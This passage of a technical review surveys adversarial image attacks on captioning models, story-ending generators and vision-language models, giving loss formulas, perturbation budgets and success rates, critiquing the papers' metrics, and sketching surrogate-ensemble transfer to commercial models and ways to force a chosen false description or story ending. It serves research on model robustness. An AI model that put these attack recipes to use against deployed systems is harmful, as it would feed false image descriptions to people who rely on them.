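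Zeng and colleagues argue that encoder-only attacks suffer from "semantic loss". To target a sentence, the attacker generates a picture of it and then aligns the adversarial image's features with those of the picture. But the picture contains details that the sentence doesn't mention, and the captioner may describe those instead. In their example, the target sentence was "a man is looking at a cell phone in a mirror". The generated picture showed this accurately, and the adversarial image's caption described the picture perfectly but missed the meaning of the sentence.

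In that example the feature alignment worked, but meaning was lost in turning the sentence into a picture and the picture back into a sentence. An attacker could avoid much of this loss by captioning several candidate pictures first and keeping one that yields the right sentence. The objection does not apply to Aafaq and colleagues, whose goal was to produce the caption of a given image.

On ViT-GPT2, the clean captions had a CLIP text similarity of 0.640 to the target sentences. Lapid and Sipper's attack raised this to 0.821, which partly supplies the target measurement missing from their own paper. A second encoder-based attack, which added queries, reached 0.832, and AAA reached 0.952. AAA optimises this score, but it also ranked first on the three other measures. It was slower, however, taking 151 seconds per image against 29 and 97 for the other two.

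However, when Zeng and colleagues replaced the Ask stage with random target words, the similarity fell to 0.795, and AAA did worse than both encoder-based attacks on three of the four measures. Much of its lead therefore comes from choosing sentences that the captioner is already close to producing for that image. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that no noise can make the captioner produce some sentences. The tests also allowed large changes to the image. The limit, ε, was 25, but it applied to the average change per pixel value, so individual pixels could change by much more.

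The two encoder-based attacks failed when Zeng and colleagues gave them CLIP's encoder in place of the victim's own. The similarities were 0.639 and 0.651, practically the same as for clean images. This dependence on the victim's encoder is why transferring attacks from surrogate models became a research problem of its own once commercial models were the target.

AICAttack, by Li and colleagues, also combines attention with differential evolution but is untargeted. It uses attention maps from a captioner such as Show, Attend and Tell to measure how strongly each pixel influenced each word, then adds up these values over the caption and keeps the half of the image with the highest totals. The search picks pixels from this region (500 for Show, Attend and Tell; 1,000 for BLIP) and changes their colour values by up to 50 steps to lower the caption's BLEU score. It needs only about five rounds.

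On COCO, AICAttack lowered the BLEU-4 score of Show, Attend and Tell by 0.131, from 0.250, and BLIP's by 0.066, from 0.266. Changing randomly chosen pixels lowered the scores by 0.130 and 0.062, so using attention to choose pixels made almost no difference by this measure. It made more difference to BLIP's BLEU-2 score, which fell by 0.104 with attention and 0.073 without it. When Show, Attend and Tell is the victim, AICAttack uses that model's own attention maps, which contradicts the claim that the attack needs no internal information.

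Li and colleagues report that AICAttack beats Show-and-Fool, which lowered BLEU-4 by 0.109 on Show, Attend and Tell. But an attack that replaces the caption with an unrelated sentence should reduce BLEU-4 to nearly zero, so they probably didn't run Show-and-Fool at full strength. Their comparison of differential evolution with PGD has a similar flaw, because PGD's step size was 8 while differential evolution could change a pixel by 50. AICAttack shows that someone with query access can damage captions by changing a small number of pixels, but it doesn't let them choose what the captions say instead.

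### Encoder-only attacks on current VLMs

VEAttack, by Mei and colleagues, is an untargeted attack on CLIP's encoder, which LLaVA and several other open VLMs use. This encoder produces one token for each patch of the image and a class token that summarises the whole. Earlier attacks often aimed at the class token, which suits classification, but models such as LLaVA read the patch tokens. VEAttack therefore minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and the altered patch tokens:

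maximise −cos(f(I + δ), f(I)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Attacking only the patch tokens damaged captions the most. LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for clean COCO images have a CIDEr of 115.5. At ε = 2/255, attacking the class token lowered this to 43.6, attacking both kinds of token lowered it to 22.0, and attacking only the patch tokens lowered it to 10.8. Mei and colleagues explain this by deriving that, with n patches, a disturbance aimed at the class token reaches the patch tokens at no more than about 3/√n of its size, or about a fifth for 256 patches. The derivation assumes nearly uniform attention between patches and a weight matrix whose largest singular value is close to 1. They measured that value at 1.23, which would raise the limit to about a quarter, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the derivation.

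At 4/255, the attack reduced the average CIDEr of three open VLMs (two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo-9B) from 104.8 to 5.8. The captions apparently kept much of their form, but their content became wrong. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions, fell from 22.4 to 2.9, while ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, fell only from 56.6 to 30.7.

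VEAttack reduced the captions' CIDEr score to 7.1, comparable to the 13.1 and 3.1 left by two white-box attacks on the same model's output, and it needed far less access. It was also faster, taking an estimated 8.5 hours for the full test set against 25.5 and 41.9. Its main advantage is that its images spoil both captions and answers to questions, whereas a white-box image optimised to spoil answers left the caption score at 58.5. However, VEAttack damages answers less than the white-box attack built for that task. It cut accuracy on the VQAv2 test from 74.5% to 38.4%, while the white-box attack cut it to 25.3%.

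The difference comes from the attacks' objectives. An attack on the output can succeed by making a few reference words improbable, which may leave the rest of the sentence intact. An attack on all patch tokens disrupts the model's representation of the whole scene, whatever the prompt. This attack still depends on the encoder used to create the images. At 16/255, images made with Qwen-VL's encoder cut that model's CIDEr score to 19.3, but LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 119.4 on them, no worse than on clean images.

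Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, return to the harder goal of making the model describe a chosen scene. Their targeted attack minimises the mean squared error between the encoder's outputs for the altered image and a target image. The untargeted version maximises the error between the outputs for the altered image and the source. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with others, ran 50 attack steps on each pair and asked the VLM for a one-sentence description. They used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to judge whether two descriptions had the same meaning. The perturbation budgets, given on a scale from 0 to 1, correspond to about 13, 26 and 51 on the 255-point pixel scale.

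| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.10 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

In one success at the smallest budget, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance. But even that budget is about three times VEAttack's 4/255, and no model reported the chosen scene in even half of the cases. The untargeted rates are probably somewhat too high, because the judge had to answer "true" if two sentences described a different main idea, object or action. Zini and colleagues don't report how often it did so for repeated descriptions of an unaltered image. But the gap between the targeted and untargeted rates is far too wide to come from the judging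 alone.

Zini and colleagues take Phi-3.5-Vision's 2% as a sign of robustness. That is hard to reconcile with the 93% for untargeted attacks on the same model, and with the fact that quadrupling the budget did not help at all. The attack may instead have aligned features that do not fully determine what the language part of Phi-3.5-Vision receives. Zini and colleagues mention that the visual features are accessible at a different point in each model and that they had to adapt the attack each time. If the aligned features are incomplete, the derivation for exact equality no longer applies, however closely the features match. Later attacks address this problem directly by aligning the visual tokens one by one.

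Attacking only the encoder takes much less computation than attacking the full model. The encoder holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in these four models. On Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds on one graphics card, while optimising through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

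## Story endings written from an image, and the attack on them, from 2021

*IgSEG* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task of image-guided story ending generation (IgSEG). A model receives the first four sentences of a story and an image of the ending, and it writes the fifth sentence. Unlike a caption, which only has to fit its picture, this sentence also has to fit the ones before it, and it may mention things that no photograph can show, such as how the characters felt.

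### What the text and the image each supply

In the main example by Huang and colleagues, the narrator goes to a gun training class with friends, where they inspect the ammunition and learn to shoot at targets. A story model that receives only the text ends with "It was a happy day", which would suit almost any outing. A captioner that receives only the image writes "Two people holding paper targets", which describes the image accurately but doesn't end the story. MGCL, the model Huang and colleagues built for the task, receives both and writes "We were proud of our hits". The "we" comes from the text, the hits probably come from the targets in the image, and the pride is a guess.

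An ending like this is harder to check than a caption. An ending is false if it contradicts the image or the earlier sentences, and many possible endings contradict neither. If an attacker got the model to write "We were embarrassed by our misses", a reader would have to look for holes in the paper targets to notice the error.

The same image can also lead to different endings, depending on the story that comes before it. Huang and colleagues tested MGCL on two accounts of a team-building trip, each paired with the same photograph of five people jumping in front of the camera. When the account described a company playing games, learning to work together and building a raft, MGCL wrote "We ended the day with a group of friends". When it described team members building several rafts and testing them in the water, MGCL wrote "They were very proud of the accomplishment". Neither ending mentions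 the jumping. An attacker who controls the image features therefore controls only part of what determines the ending.

### Two datasets and three models

Huang and colleagues made their dataset, VIST-E, from VIST, a collection of photo series with five-sentence stories. They kept the first four sentences, the last sentence and the last photograph of each story, and dropped stories with damaged images or with sentences of more than 40 words. This left 49,913 stories: 39,920 for training, 4,963 for validation and 5,030 for testing.

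Xue, Qian and colleagues (2022) built the second dataset, LSMDC-E, from descriptions of film scenes. Each story again has five sentences, and the film frames for the last sentence serve as the ending's images. The dataset has 20,151 stories for training, 1,477 for validation and 2,005 for testing, with at most 20 words per sentence. It is not public, so Wang, Hu and Hong (2023), in *Iterative Adversarial Attack on Image-guided Story Ending Generation*, rebuilt it from the published description before attacking models trained on it. Both datasets have only one human-written ending per story to compare generated endings with, whereas COCO has five captions per photograph.

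MGCL turns each of the story's four sentences into a graph that links words by their grammatical relations, and a graph network updates each word's features with those of its neighbours. A summary of each sentence becomes an extra node in the next sentence's graph, so information passes from earlier sentences to later ones. The pre-trained classifier ResNet-152 extracts image features for a 7 × 7 grid of regions. A recurrent decoder then writes the ending. For each word of the ending, it goes through the four sentences in order, and at each one it weights the sentence's words and the image regions by relevance.

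The Multimodal Memory Transformer (MMT), by Xue and colleagues, uses a transformer to combine the text and the image. Its cross-modal attention network relates details in the text to details in the image.

Zhou and Long (2023), in *Multimodal Event Transformer for Image-guided Story Ending Generation*, argue that these models combine features without first working out what is happening. Their model (MET) extracts events from the text, each consisting of a verb and the people or things involved in it. An object detector finds up to ten objects in the image, and a second network names the relations between them. MET connects the two resulting graphs through the nodes that stand for whole sentences and the whole image. A gate then decides how much of each source goes into the next word:

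ĥ = λ · h_image + (1 − λ) · h_text + h

Here h is the decoder's current state, h_image and h_text are the information it has selected from the two sources, and λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.1 for a word, the image supplies a tenth of the new information, and a disturbance of h_image reaches the decoder at a tenth of its size. But λ depends on both sources, so an altered image could also change λ.

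For a story about an award ceremony, MGCL generated the ending "we ended the day with a great time". MET detected a soldier in the image and generated an ending in which the soldiers were singing together at the end of the ceremony. The table gives the published scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | BLEU-1, VIST-E | BLEU-4, VIST-E | CIDEr, VIST-E | BLEU-1, LSMDC-E | BLEU-4, LSMDC-E | CIDEr, LSMDC-E |
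|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGCL | 22.57 | 2.49 | 21.46 | 15.89 | 0.00 | 9.16 |
| MMT | 22.87 | 2.61 | 25.41 | 18.52 | 1.13 | 12.41 |
| MET | 24.31 | 2.73 | 26.47 | 19.98 | 1.77 | 13.85 |

These scores are very low. On the same scale, Show, Attend and Tell has a BLEU-4 of about 25 for captions. BLEU-4 is low for story endings mainly because two people who finish the same story rarely use the same four words in a row. The endings still make some sense. In a test by Zhou and Long, three people rated 100 endings per model from 1 to 5. MET received 3.49 for grammar, 3.37 for logic and 2.94 for relevance to the image, and MGCL received 3.36, 3.15 and 2.66.

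Small differences in how a metric is computed can also make comparisons between models misleading. The published METEOR scores on VIST-E are 7.84 for MGCL and 15.55 for MMT, but the two papers probably used different versions of METEOR. When Wang and colleagues reran MGCL, its METEOR score was 14.30, while its BLEU-1 score stayed almost the same.

### How much an image contributes to a story

An attack on the image can only change what the model takes from the image. Huang and colleagues measured how much MGCL gains from images by training it without them. On VIST-E, its BLEU-1 fell from 22.57 to 20.27 and its ROUGE-L from 21.66 to 21.01. KE-GPT2, a language model with added commonsense knowledge, reached a BLEU-1 of 21.92 from the text alone, close to MGCL's score with the image. When the researchers added image features to T-CVAE, another text model, its BLEU-1 fell from 20.36 to 14.34.

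By these measures, most of the ending comes from the text. But they count only words that also occur in the reference, so they miss many of the details that an image adds. With images, MGCL's endings contained 19% more nouns, 22% more verbs and 12% more adjectives. In the gun class example, adding the image turned a generic ending into a specific one.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Visualize Before You Write*, tested whether an image helps even when it contains no information about the ending. Their method, iNLG, uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to draw a picture of the text so far. CLIP turns the picture into features, and a small network converts these into 20 vectors that precede the text in the input to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. A second training objective rewards text whose features resemble the picture's. In the story task, the model receives a title and a first sentence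 and writes the next four.

The pictures helped most when training data was scarce. With 1% of the training stories, GPT-2 tended to repeat itself. In one continuation of a story about a day at the mall, all four sentences said that the characters had bought a new car. With iNLG, the characters were "swamped by the crowds". The share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 14.4% to 3.4%. MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated texts with that of human texts, rose from 9.1 to 35.9. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of each text with its reference, rose only from 21.2 to 23.0.

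With all the training data and a larger GPT-2, adding pictures raised MAUVE from 82.8 to 87.8 and BERTScore from 31.9 to 32.0. The pictures thus made the stories more like human writing in general but hardly closer to the particular story a person had written. This is expected, since the picture is generated from the text and cannot show what happens next. Zhu and colleagues also found that generated pictures helped more than pictures from a web search, so the content of the picture matters to some degree.

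Human judges saw a smaller difference when Zhu and colleagues had three of them compare 100 pairs of stories from models trained on 1% of the data. They found the iNLG story more coherent in 39.3% of comparisons and the text-only story more coherent in 34.0%, with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce that difference, which is 118 ratings against 102. The judges found the iNLG story more informative in 44.3% of comparisons and the text-only story more informative in 33.0%.

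*A Character-Centric Creative Story Generation via Imagination* (2024) presents a system that takes story elements from descriptions of generated images. DALL-E 3 draws the background, the protagonist and the main plot, and GPT-4o describes the drawings in detail. Because the writing stage in such a system depends on captions, the caption attacks in the previous sections would matter for stories too.

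### How current models write from images

Researchers have continued to build dedicated IgSEG models. *Multi-Granularity Feature Fusion for Image-guided Story Ending Generation* (2024), for example, describes one that selects the part of the scene most relevant to the text. But a general VLM can now do the task without special training, and most evidence on how such models write stories comes from related tasks.

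In *MMCOMET* (2026), researchers gave LLaVA a storyline and the photographs from VIST. LLaVA's stories averaged 52 words. They scored 82.2 on RoViST, an automatic measure of visual storytelling, compared with 77.7 for the earlier system SCO-VIST. Adding commonsense knowledge and related images raised the score to 83.5. LLaVA had a written storyline to follow, so these scores don't measure how much it relied on the photographs.

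According to *LogicGaze* (2026), the main weakness of such stories is that VLMs write fluent, well-structured narratives that the images often barely support. A model can continue a story with what usually follows in similar texts, even if the image shows something else. The benchmark therefore offers models alternatives that read well but contradict the image. Since some endings will contradict even an unaltered image, researchers have to count these before they can attribute false endings to an attack.

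*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that Ilinykh and colleagues compared human and machine stories about sequences of film images. The human stories had the highest combined score for coherence, although they seemed less directly tied to details in the images. A good story can apparently leave out much of what is visible, so a missing detail is weak evidence of an attack.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, studied when a vision-language model still needs the image while it writes an answer. They cut off the model's direct access to the image partway through but kept what it had already computed. Accuracy fell if they did this before the model had stated the attribute it was asked about. When they replaced the internal states that came from the image, the answers shifted towards the content of the replacement.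 Giving the model the attributes as text made it less dependent on the image.

Their experiments used questions rather than stories. If the result carries over, an altered image will have little influence on facts the story has already stated and more on those it has left open. If the story says "it rained all day", altering the image to look sunny may change little in the ending. Altering it to show a different person at the door in the last scene may change more, if the text hasn't said who is there.

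### Iterative-attack, step by step

Wang and colleagues attacked a story's text and image together. They argue that when an attack disturbs only one, the model can recover the missing information from the other. Their method, Iterative-attack, is untargeted and white-box. It needs the human-written ending to compute the loss and to decide when to stop.

The attack begins with the four sentences of context. It replaces one word at a time with a mask and records how much the model's output score changes:

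Q_w = F(text, image) − F(text without w, image)

As an invented example, suppose the full story of the gun class scores 8.0, but scores 5.5 with "targets" masked and 7.6 with "ammo" masked. "Targets" then has an importance of 2.5 and "ammo" has an importance of 0.4, so the attack tries "targets" first. The attack lists the ten most important words.

The attack generates substitutes for the first word on the list. Some are misspellings that resemble typos, and others are words that the language model BERT predicts as likely in that position. The attack inserts the first substitute into the story and then runs PGD on the image, with the altered text as input. The perturbation budget is 4/255, and PGD takes 20 steps of 0.4/255 each. The victim model then writes an ending for the altered story and image.

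The attack succeeds if this ending scores at most half as much as the original one:

BLEU(new ending, y) / BLEU(original ending, y) ≤ 0.5

If the score is still too high, the attack discards the altered image, inserts the next substitute and runs PGD again from the clean image. The attack is iterative in that it computes a new perturbation for each candidate text. If no substitute works, it keeps the one with the greatest loss and moves on to the next word. If changing two words doesn't work, the attack stops, so it never tries most of the ten words on the list.

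The printed formulas contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues define the loss as the average log probability of the human ending,

L = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | text′, image′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

and write that the attack minimises it. But their formula for updating the image adds the sign of the gradient, which increases L. If the model gives a word of the human ending a probability of 0.2, its log probability is −1.61, and increasing this value brings the probability closer to 1. Followed literally, the formula would help the model write the right ending. The step makes sense if L is the negative log probability, which also fits the rule of keeping the substitute with the greatest loss. Since the attack did lower BLEU, the code probably has the minus sign that the formula lacks.

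### What the attack achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on MGCL, MMT and two general text models, Seq2Seq and Transformer, to which they attached image features. They compared the attack with three others. Co-attack changes the text first and then the image, and does not return to the text. kNN and CharSwap change only the text. kNN replaces words with others that have similar features, and CharSwap swaps letters within a word. All of them could change at most two words.

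| Model | Dataset | Iterative-attack | Co-attack | kNN | CharSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | VIST-E | 57.1% | 25.8% | 23.3% | 31.7% |
| Transformer | VIST-E | 35.0% | 22.8% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| MGCL | VIST-E | 50.4% | 39.2% | 15.5% | 15.3% |
| MMT | VIST-E | 39.7% | 30.0% | 14.9% | 15.6% |
| Seq2Seq | LSMDC-E | 57.1% | 23.7% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| Transformer | LSMDC-E | 31.7% | 20.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
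| MGCL | LSMDC-E | 47.2% | 25.8% | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| MMT | LSMDC-E | 52.3% | 36.9% | 19.0% | 20.2% |

Iterative-attack had the highest success rate in every row, from 31.7% to 57.1%. The rate rose when the attack could change more words. On the first 100 stories of VIST-E, its success rate against MGCL was 54% with one changed word, 66% with two and 82% with five. These 100 stories were easier to attack than average, since the rate with two changed words was only 50.4% on the whole test set.

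Wang and colleagues conclude from the weak results of kNN and CharSwap that changing only the text is not enough. The results of their ablation, in which they switched off parts of the attack on MGCL, do not fit that conclusion.

| What the attack changes | Success, VIST-E | Success, LSMDC-E | Average fall in BLEU, VIST-E | Average fall in BLEU, LSMDC-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 50.4% | 47.2% | 49% | 42% |
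| Text only | 38.5% | 45.6% | 34% | 58% |
| Image only | 22.5% | 15.1% | 24% | 16% |

With better substitutes, the text-only version had more than twice the success rate of either kNN or CharSwap on both datasets. On LSMDC-E, it also did much better than Co-attack, which changes the image as well. Adding the image attack raised the success rate on LSMDC-E by only 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 stories if all 2,005 test stories counted, and BLEU fell further on average without the image attack. On VIST-E, the image attack added 12 points to the success rate.

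These figures don't establish that the two attacks strengthen each other. Suppose someone ran the text-only and the image-only attack separately on every VIST-E story and counted a success if either worked. If the two succeeded independently, the combined rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.385) × (1 − 0.225) = 52.3%,

slightly more than the 50.4% for Iterative-attack. On LSMDC-E, the same calculation gives 53.8%, compared with 47.2%. In reality, some stories are probably easy for both attacks, which would lower the combined rate. Wang and colleagues could have settled the matter by reporting how many stories at least one of the separate attacks had broken.

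In the last row of the ablation, an almost invisible change to the image alone halved BLEU for 22.5% and 15.1% of stories. At the same budget of 4/255, VEAttack reduced the CIDEr of VLM captions by about 94%. The comparison is rough because the models, attacks and measures differ, but it fits the finding that stories depend more on the text than on the image.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They attacked two models that translate English captions into German using the photograph as an additional input. The source sentence nearly determines the translation, and the image-only attack succeeded for 1.0% and 1.5% of captions. A text-only attack that changed one word succeeded for 43.6% and 44.8%.

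Wang and colleagues' analysis of failed attacks supports the same conclusion. They used heat maps to show which part of the image MMT focused on. In two successful examples, the focus moved after the attack. In a failed one, it hardly moved, and the ending had little to do with the image even before the attack. They report that many failures were like this. A model can therefore withstand an image attack because it ignores the image, which is no advantage in a task that depends on the image.

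### What a halved BLEU score means

Under the success rule, an ending with half the BLEU score counts as bad. An invented case for the gun class shows how the rule can count a good ending as bad and a bad ending as good. The human ending is "we took our paper targets home at the end". The calculation uses BLEU-2, the geometric mean of the shares of matching words and matching word pairs.

| Ending | Matching words | Matching pairs | BLEU-2 | Share of original score | Result |
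|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "we held our paper targets up at the end" | 7 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 0.62 | 100% | – |
| After attack A: "afterwards my friends and I showed off our paper targets" | 3 of 10 | 2 of 9 | 0.26 | 41% | Success |
| After attack B: "we held our silver trophies up at the end" | 5 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 0.37 | 60% | Failure |

The rule counts Ending A as a successful attack even though it fits both the story and the image, and counts Ending B as a failure even though it mentions trophies that don't exist. This is because it measures how much of the reference wording has disappeared. Changing the first few words can greatly affect this measure, because the rest of the sentence then changes too.

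Wang and colleagues don't state which version of BLEU they used for the rule. With standard BLEU-4, the original ending in the table would score zero, because it shares no sequence of four words with the reference. MGCL's BLEU-4 is 0.00 for the whole LSMDC-E test set, and Wang and colleagues discarded every story whose original ending had a BLEU of zero, so practically no stories would remain for MGCL on that dataset. The rule must therefore use shorter sequences or a smoothed version of the score.

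They discarded these stories to avoid inflating the results, since a score of zero cannot fall any further. But the remaining stories are those where the model's original wording happened to overlap with the human ending. Some of that overlap is luck, and a new ending of the same quality would on average score lower. Even a harmless change to the input would therefore tend to lower these stories' BLEU scores. Readers cannot judge the size of this effect without knowing how many stories remain.

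The attack also gets many chances to satisfy the rule, because it produces a new ending for every substitute and stops at the first one with a low enough score. If each harmless change had a 3% chance of halving BLEU, at least one of 20 changes would do so 46% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test random substitutes and random noise with the same number of tries, which would have shown how much of the success rate comes from repetition. The unequal number of tries also affects the ablation, because the text-only version can try many substitutes, while the image-only version has none and presumably gets a single run of PGD.

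A further difficulty is that changing a story's text may change which ending is correct. One of the VIST-E stories mentions a diving trip. Adding one letter makes it a driving trip, and an ending about the road would then be correct. BERT's substitutes can cause the same problem, because a word that fits a sentence may not mean the same as the one it replaces. For example, "friends" and "cousins" fit equally well in many places. Visible edits to an image pose a similar problem, since they may change the correct description.

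Wang and colleagues check for such changes by comparing the features of the original and altered text. They write that the similarity exceeds 0.95 in all cases, but their results list 0.93 for Transformer on VIST-E and exactly 0.95 for MMT. Even 0.96 is weak evidence, because changing two words in four sentences leaves most of the text as it was. They also measure perplexity, which is higher when GPT-2 assigns the text a lower probability. For MGCL on LSMDC-E, perplexity was 128 in the image-only attack, which leaves the text unchanged, and 176 after the full attack, so the altered film stories read less naturally than the originals. On VIST-E, it rose only from 79 to 83.

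Both measures apply to the altered story, not to the model's ending. Wang and colleagues warn of endings that may be grammatical but inappropriate or misleading. They do not measure how many endings are fluent or how many contradict the image, so the 31.7% to 57.1% are rates of changed wording, and the share of false endings is unknown. To measure fluency and contradictions, people or a language model would have to judge the endings from before and after the attack, with access to the story and the clean image.

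### Forcing a chosen ending

Wang and colleagues describe theirs as the first multimodal attack on a task that generates text from several kinds of input. They did not try to produce a chosen ending or test the attack on a current VLM. How well an attacker could steer a story therefore still has to be inferred from attacks on captions.

In the white-box setting, a targeted attack would use the same formula as for captions. The attacker would replace the human ending y with a chosen one and change the image to make the chosen ending's words more probable. Since the story already makes some endings more probable than others, "We failed the course" should be easier to force after the story about the gun class than "The cake was delicious". Xu and colleagues found similar limits for captioning models.

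Feature alignment would offer less control over the words but might produce a more convincing falsehood. The story's four sentences are part of the prompt, so if the altered image's features exactly matched the target image's, the model would write the same ending for both. If the target showed a hospital waiting room, a capable model might end the story about the gun class with "We spent the evening in the emergency room". The attacker wouldn't have to invent the accident, because the model would connect the false scene to the story.

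The attack would need access only to the visual encoder, and MGCL uses a publicly available one, ResNet-152. But the match would have to be close. If it were imperfect, a current VLM might combine the paper targets and the waiting room in a single scene, the semantic fusion that Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar observed in descriptions. An attacker who can poison the model's training data can instead make it produce persuasive false text from unaltered images.

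## Making commercial models report a different image, from 2023

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the visual encoders of their commercial models, so attackers usually build their images using open models as surrogates. These images often fail to work on other models, as when Zeng and colleagues used CLIP as the surrogate. But by August 2026, an attack built on five open models had made recent commercial models report the main subject of a chosen target image in 56% to 81% of cases.

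### Aiming at a sentence or at an image

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, built images on surrogates such as CLIP and tested them on larger open VLMs. Because CLIP also encodes text, the target can be an image or a sentence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, describe both versions. With a target image, the attack aligns image features, as Lapid and Sipper's does. With a target sentence S, it minimises

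1 − cos( f(I′), g(S) )

where f is CLIP's image encoder and g its text encoder.

Attacks work better when they aim for a target image rather than a target text. *Chain of Attack*, by Xie, Bie and colleagues, compares the methods on UniDiffuser, an open model that handles both images and text. The CLIP score, which measures how close the model's response is to the target, was 65.6 with a text target and 70.0 with an image target. It rose to 74.3 when the attacker also queried the victim model and used its responses to refine the attack image.

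These methods hardly work on newer models. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-tested the attack by Zhao and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-8B and five commercial models, using 100 images, perturbations of up to 16/255 and three choices of surrogate. The success rate was between 0% and 4% in every test.

### Why images transfer, and why a chosen target is harder

Encoders trained on similar photographs for similar purposes learn partly similar features. If two encoders both respond to the outline of a cat's ears, a perturbation that imitates this outline can affect both. But gradient descent exploits whatever lowers the loss on the surrogate, including quirks no other model shares.

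Using several surrogates helps to separate the part of the gradient that encoders share from the part specific to each one. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared part has size 1 and the specific part has size 2. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging over M surrogates leaves the shared part at 1 and shrinks the rest to about 2/√M, which is 1 for four surrogates. Real encoders have some quirks in common, so the actual gain should be smaller, but it can still be large. When Sun and colleagues tested M-Attack, a 2025 method, on GPT-5-mini, it succeeded for 26% of images with one CLIP encoder as surrogate, 34% with a larger one and 63% with both.

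Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because they have to bring the victim's features close to one particular meaning, whereas many different changes are enough for an untargeted attack. The attacker also has to do this without seeing the victim's feature space. Even with the victim's own encoder, targeted attacks rarely succeeded in tests by Zini and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues blame two habits of earlier attacks for poor transfer. One is the use of a single target image. A photograph of a cat shows one cat in one pose, and the surrogate may match it by details that mean little to another model. They therefore generate many pictures of the target sentence, keep the ones that fit it best and align the adversarial image with a weighted mixture:

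loss = 1 − Σₖ wₖ · cos( f(I′), f(Iₖ) )

The weights wₖ add up to 1 and are larger for pictures closer to the sentence. Attacks also tend to match only the encoder's final output. SGHA-Attack matches features from intermediate layers as well, on the reasoning that a victim model with a different final stage may still process early features similarly.

### Chain of Attack

Xie and colleagues thought that earlier attacks neglected the link between what an image shows and how a text describes it. Their method represents each picture by a mixture of its image features and the text features of its caption C:

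F = α · f(I) + (1 − α) · g(C)

The attack computes F for the clean image, the target and the current adversarial image. After each change to the pixels, a public captioning model describes the adversarial image again, so both parts of its F change. Minimizing the loss moves the adversarial image's F towards the target's and away from the clean image's.

In one example, the source image showed a black and white bird on rocks among purple flowers, and the target was "A man and a boy playing baseball on a grass field". The captions went from "Biological species on a rock" through "A bird in the park" and "Baseball player catching a ball in the outfield" to "Two young boys playing baseball on a field", while similarity to the target rose from 51.9 to 93.6. These captions come from the public model used in building the image, so they show progress on that model rather than on a victim model.

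On UniDiffuser, Chain of Attack reached a CLIP score of 75.2 without queries, slightly above the 74.3 for the older attack that used them. This did not carry over to newer models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) re-tested it in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, where it averaged 0.2% on six open models and 0.1% on six commercial ones. They chose their own surrogates and number of steps, which may not have suited it, but such low averages suggest that better captions during the optimisation do not solve the transfer problem.

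### From the whole picture to its parts

At every step, M-Attack, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), takes random crops of the adversarial image and the target, resizes them and aligns their features in the surrogate models. A perturbation that works only on the whole image at one size will fail on most crops, so the optimisation has to build details of the target into many parts of the image. This also prepares the image for commercial systems, which may resize it or cut it up before encoding it.

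M-Attack still compares one summary vector per crop. FOA-Attack (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison of patches, and IAU-FOA, the 2026 attack by Jia and colleagues, extends it. Both keep a global loss on the summary vector z, usually the encoder's class token:

L_global = 1 − cos( z(I′), z(Iₜ) )

For the patches, the attack first has to decide which ones belong together. The target's cat may sit on the left and the source's dog on the right, so matching by position makes little sense. Many patches are also nearly identical pieces of sky or grass. The attack therefore sorts each image's patches into K clusters with similar features and represents each cluster by its average. The cost of matching adversarial cluster xᵢ with target cluster yⱼ is

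cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos( xᵢ, yⱼ )

Optimal transport then chooses the matches. It is the mathematics of moving piles of earth into holes with the least total effort. Each adversarial cluster is a pile with a mass of 1/K, and each target cluster is a hole that holds 1/K. The plan Pᵢⱼ states how much mass goes from pile i to hole j, and the local loss is the total cost:

L_local = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · cᵢⱼ

L = L_global + λ · L_local

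The attack treats the plan as fixed when it computes the gradient, so Pᵢⱼ sets how strongly the attack pulls cluster i towards target cluster j.

In an invented example, the source image shows a dog on a lawn and the target shows a cat on a sofa. Each image has two clusters, each with half the mass. The dog has a similarity of 0.8 to the cat and 0.3 to the sofa, while the lawn has a similarity of 0.2 to the cat and 0.1 to the sofa. If distance is one minus similarity, matching the dog with the cat and the lawn with the sofa gives a total distance of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The opposite matching gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.75, so the first is selected. It pairs the animals sensibly, but half of the local effort goes into turning the lawn into a sofa, even though they are the least similar pair.

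IAU-FOA relaxes the rule that every cluster must use up its mass. It measures how good a counterpart each adversarial cluster has:

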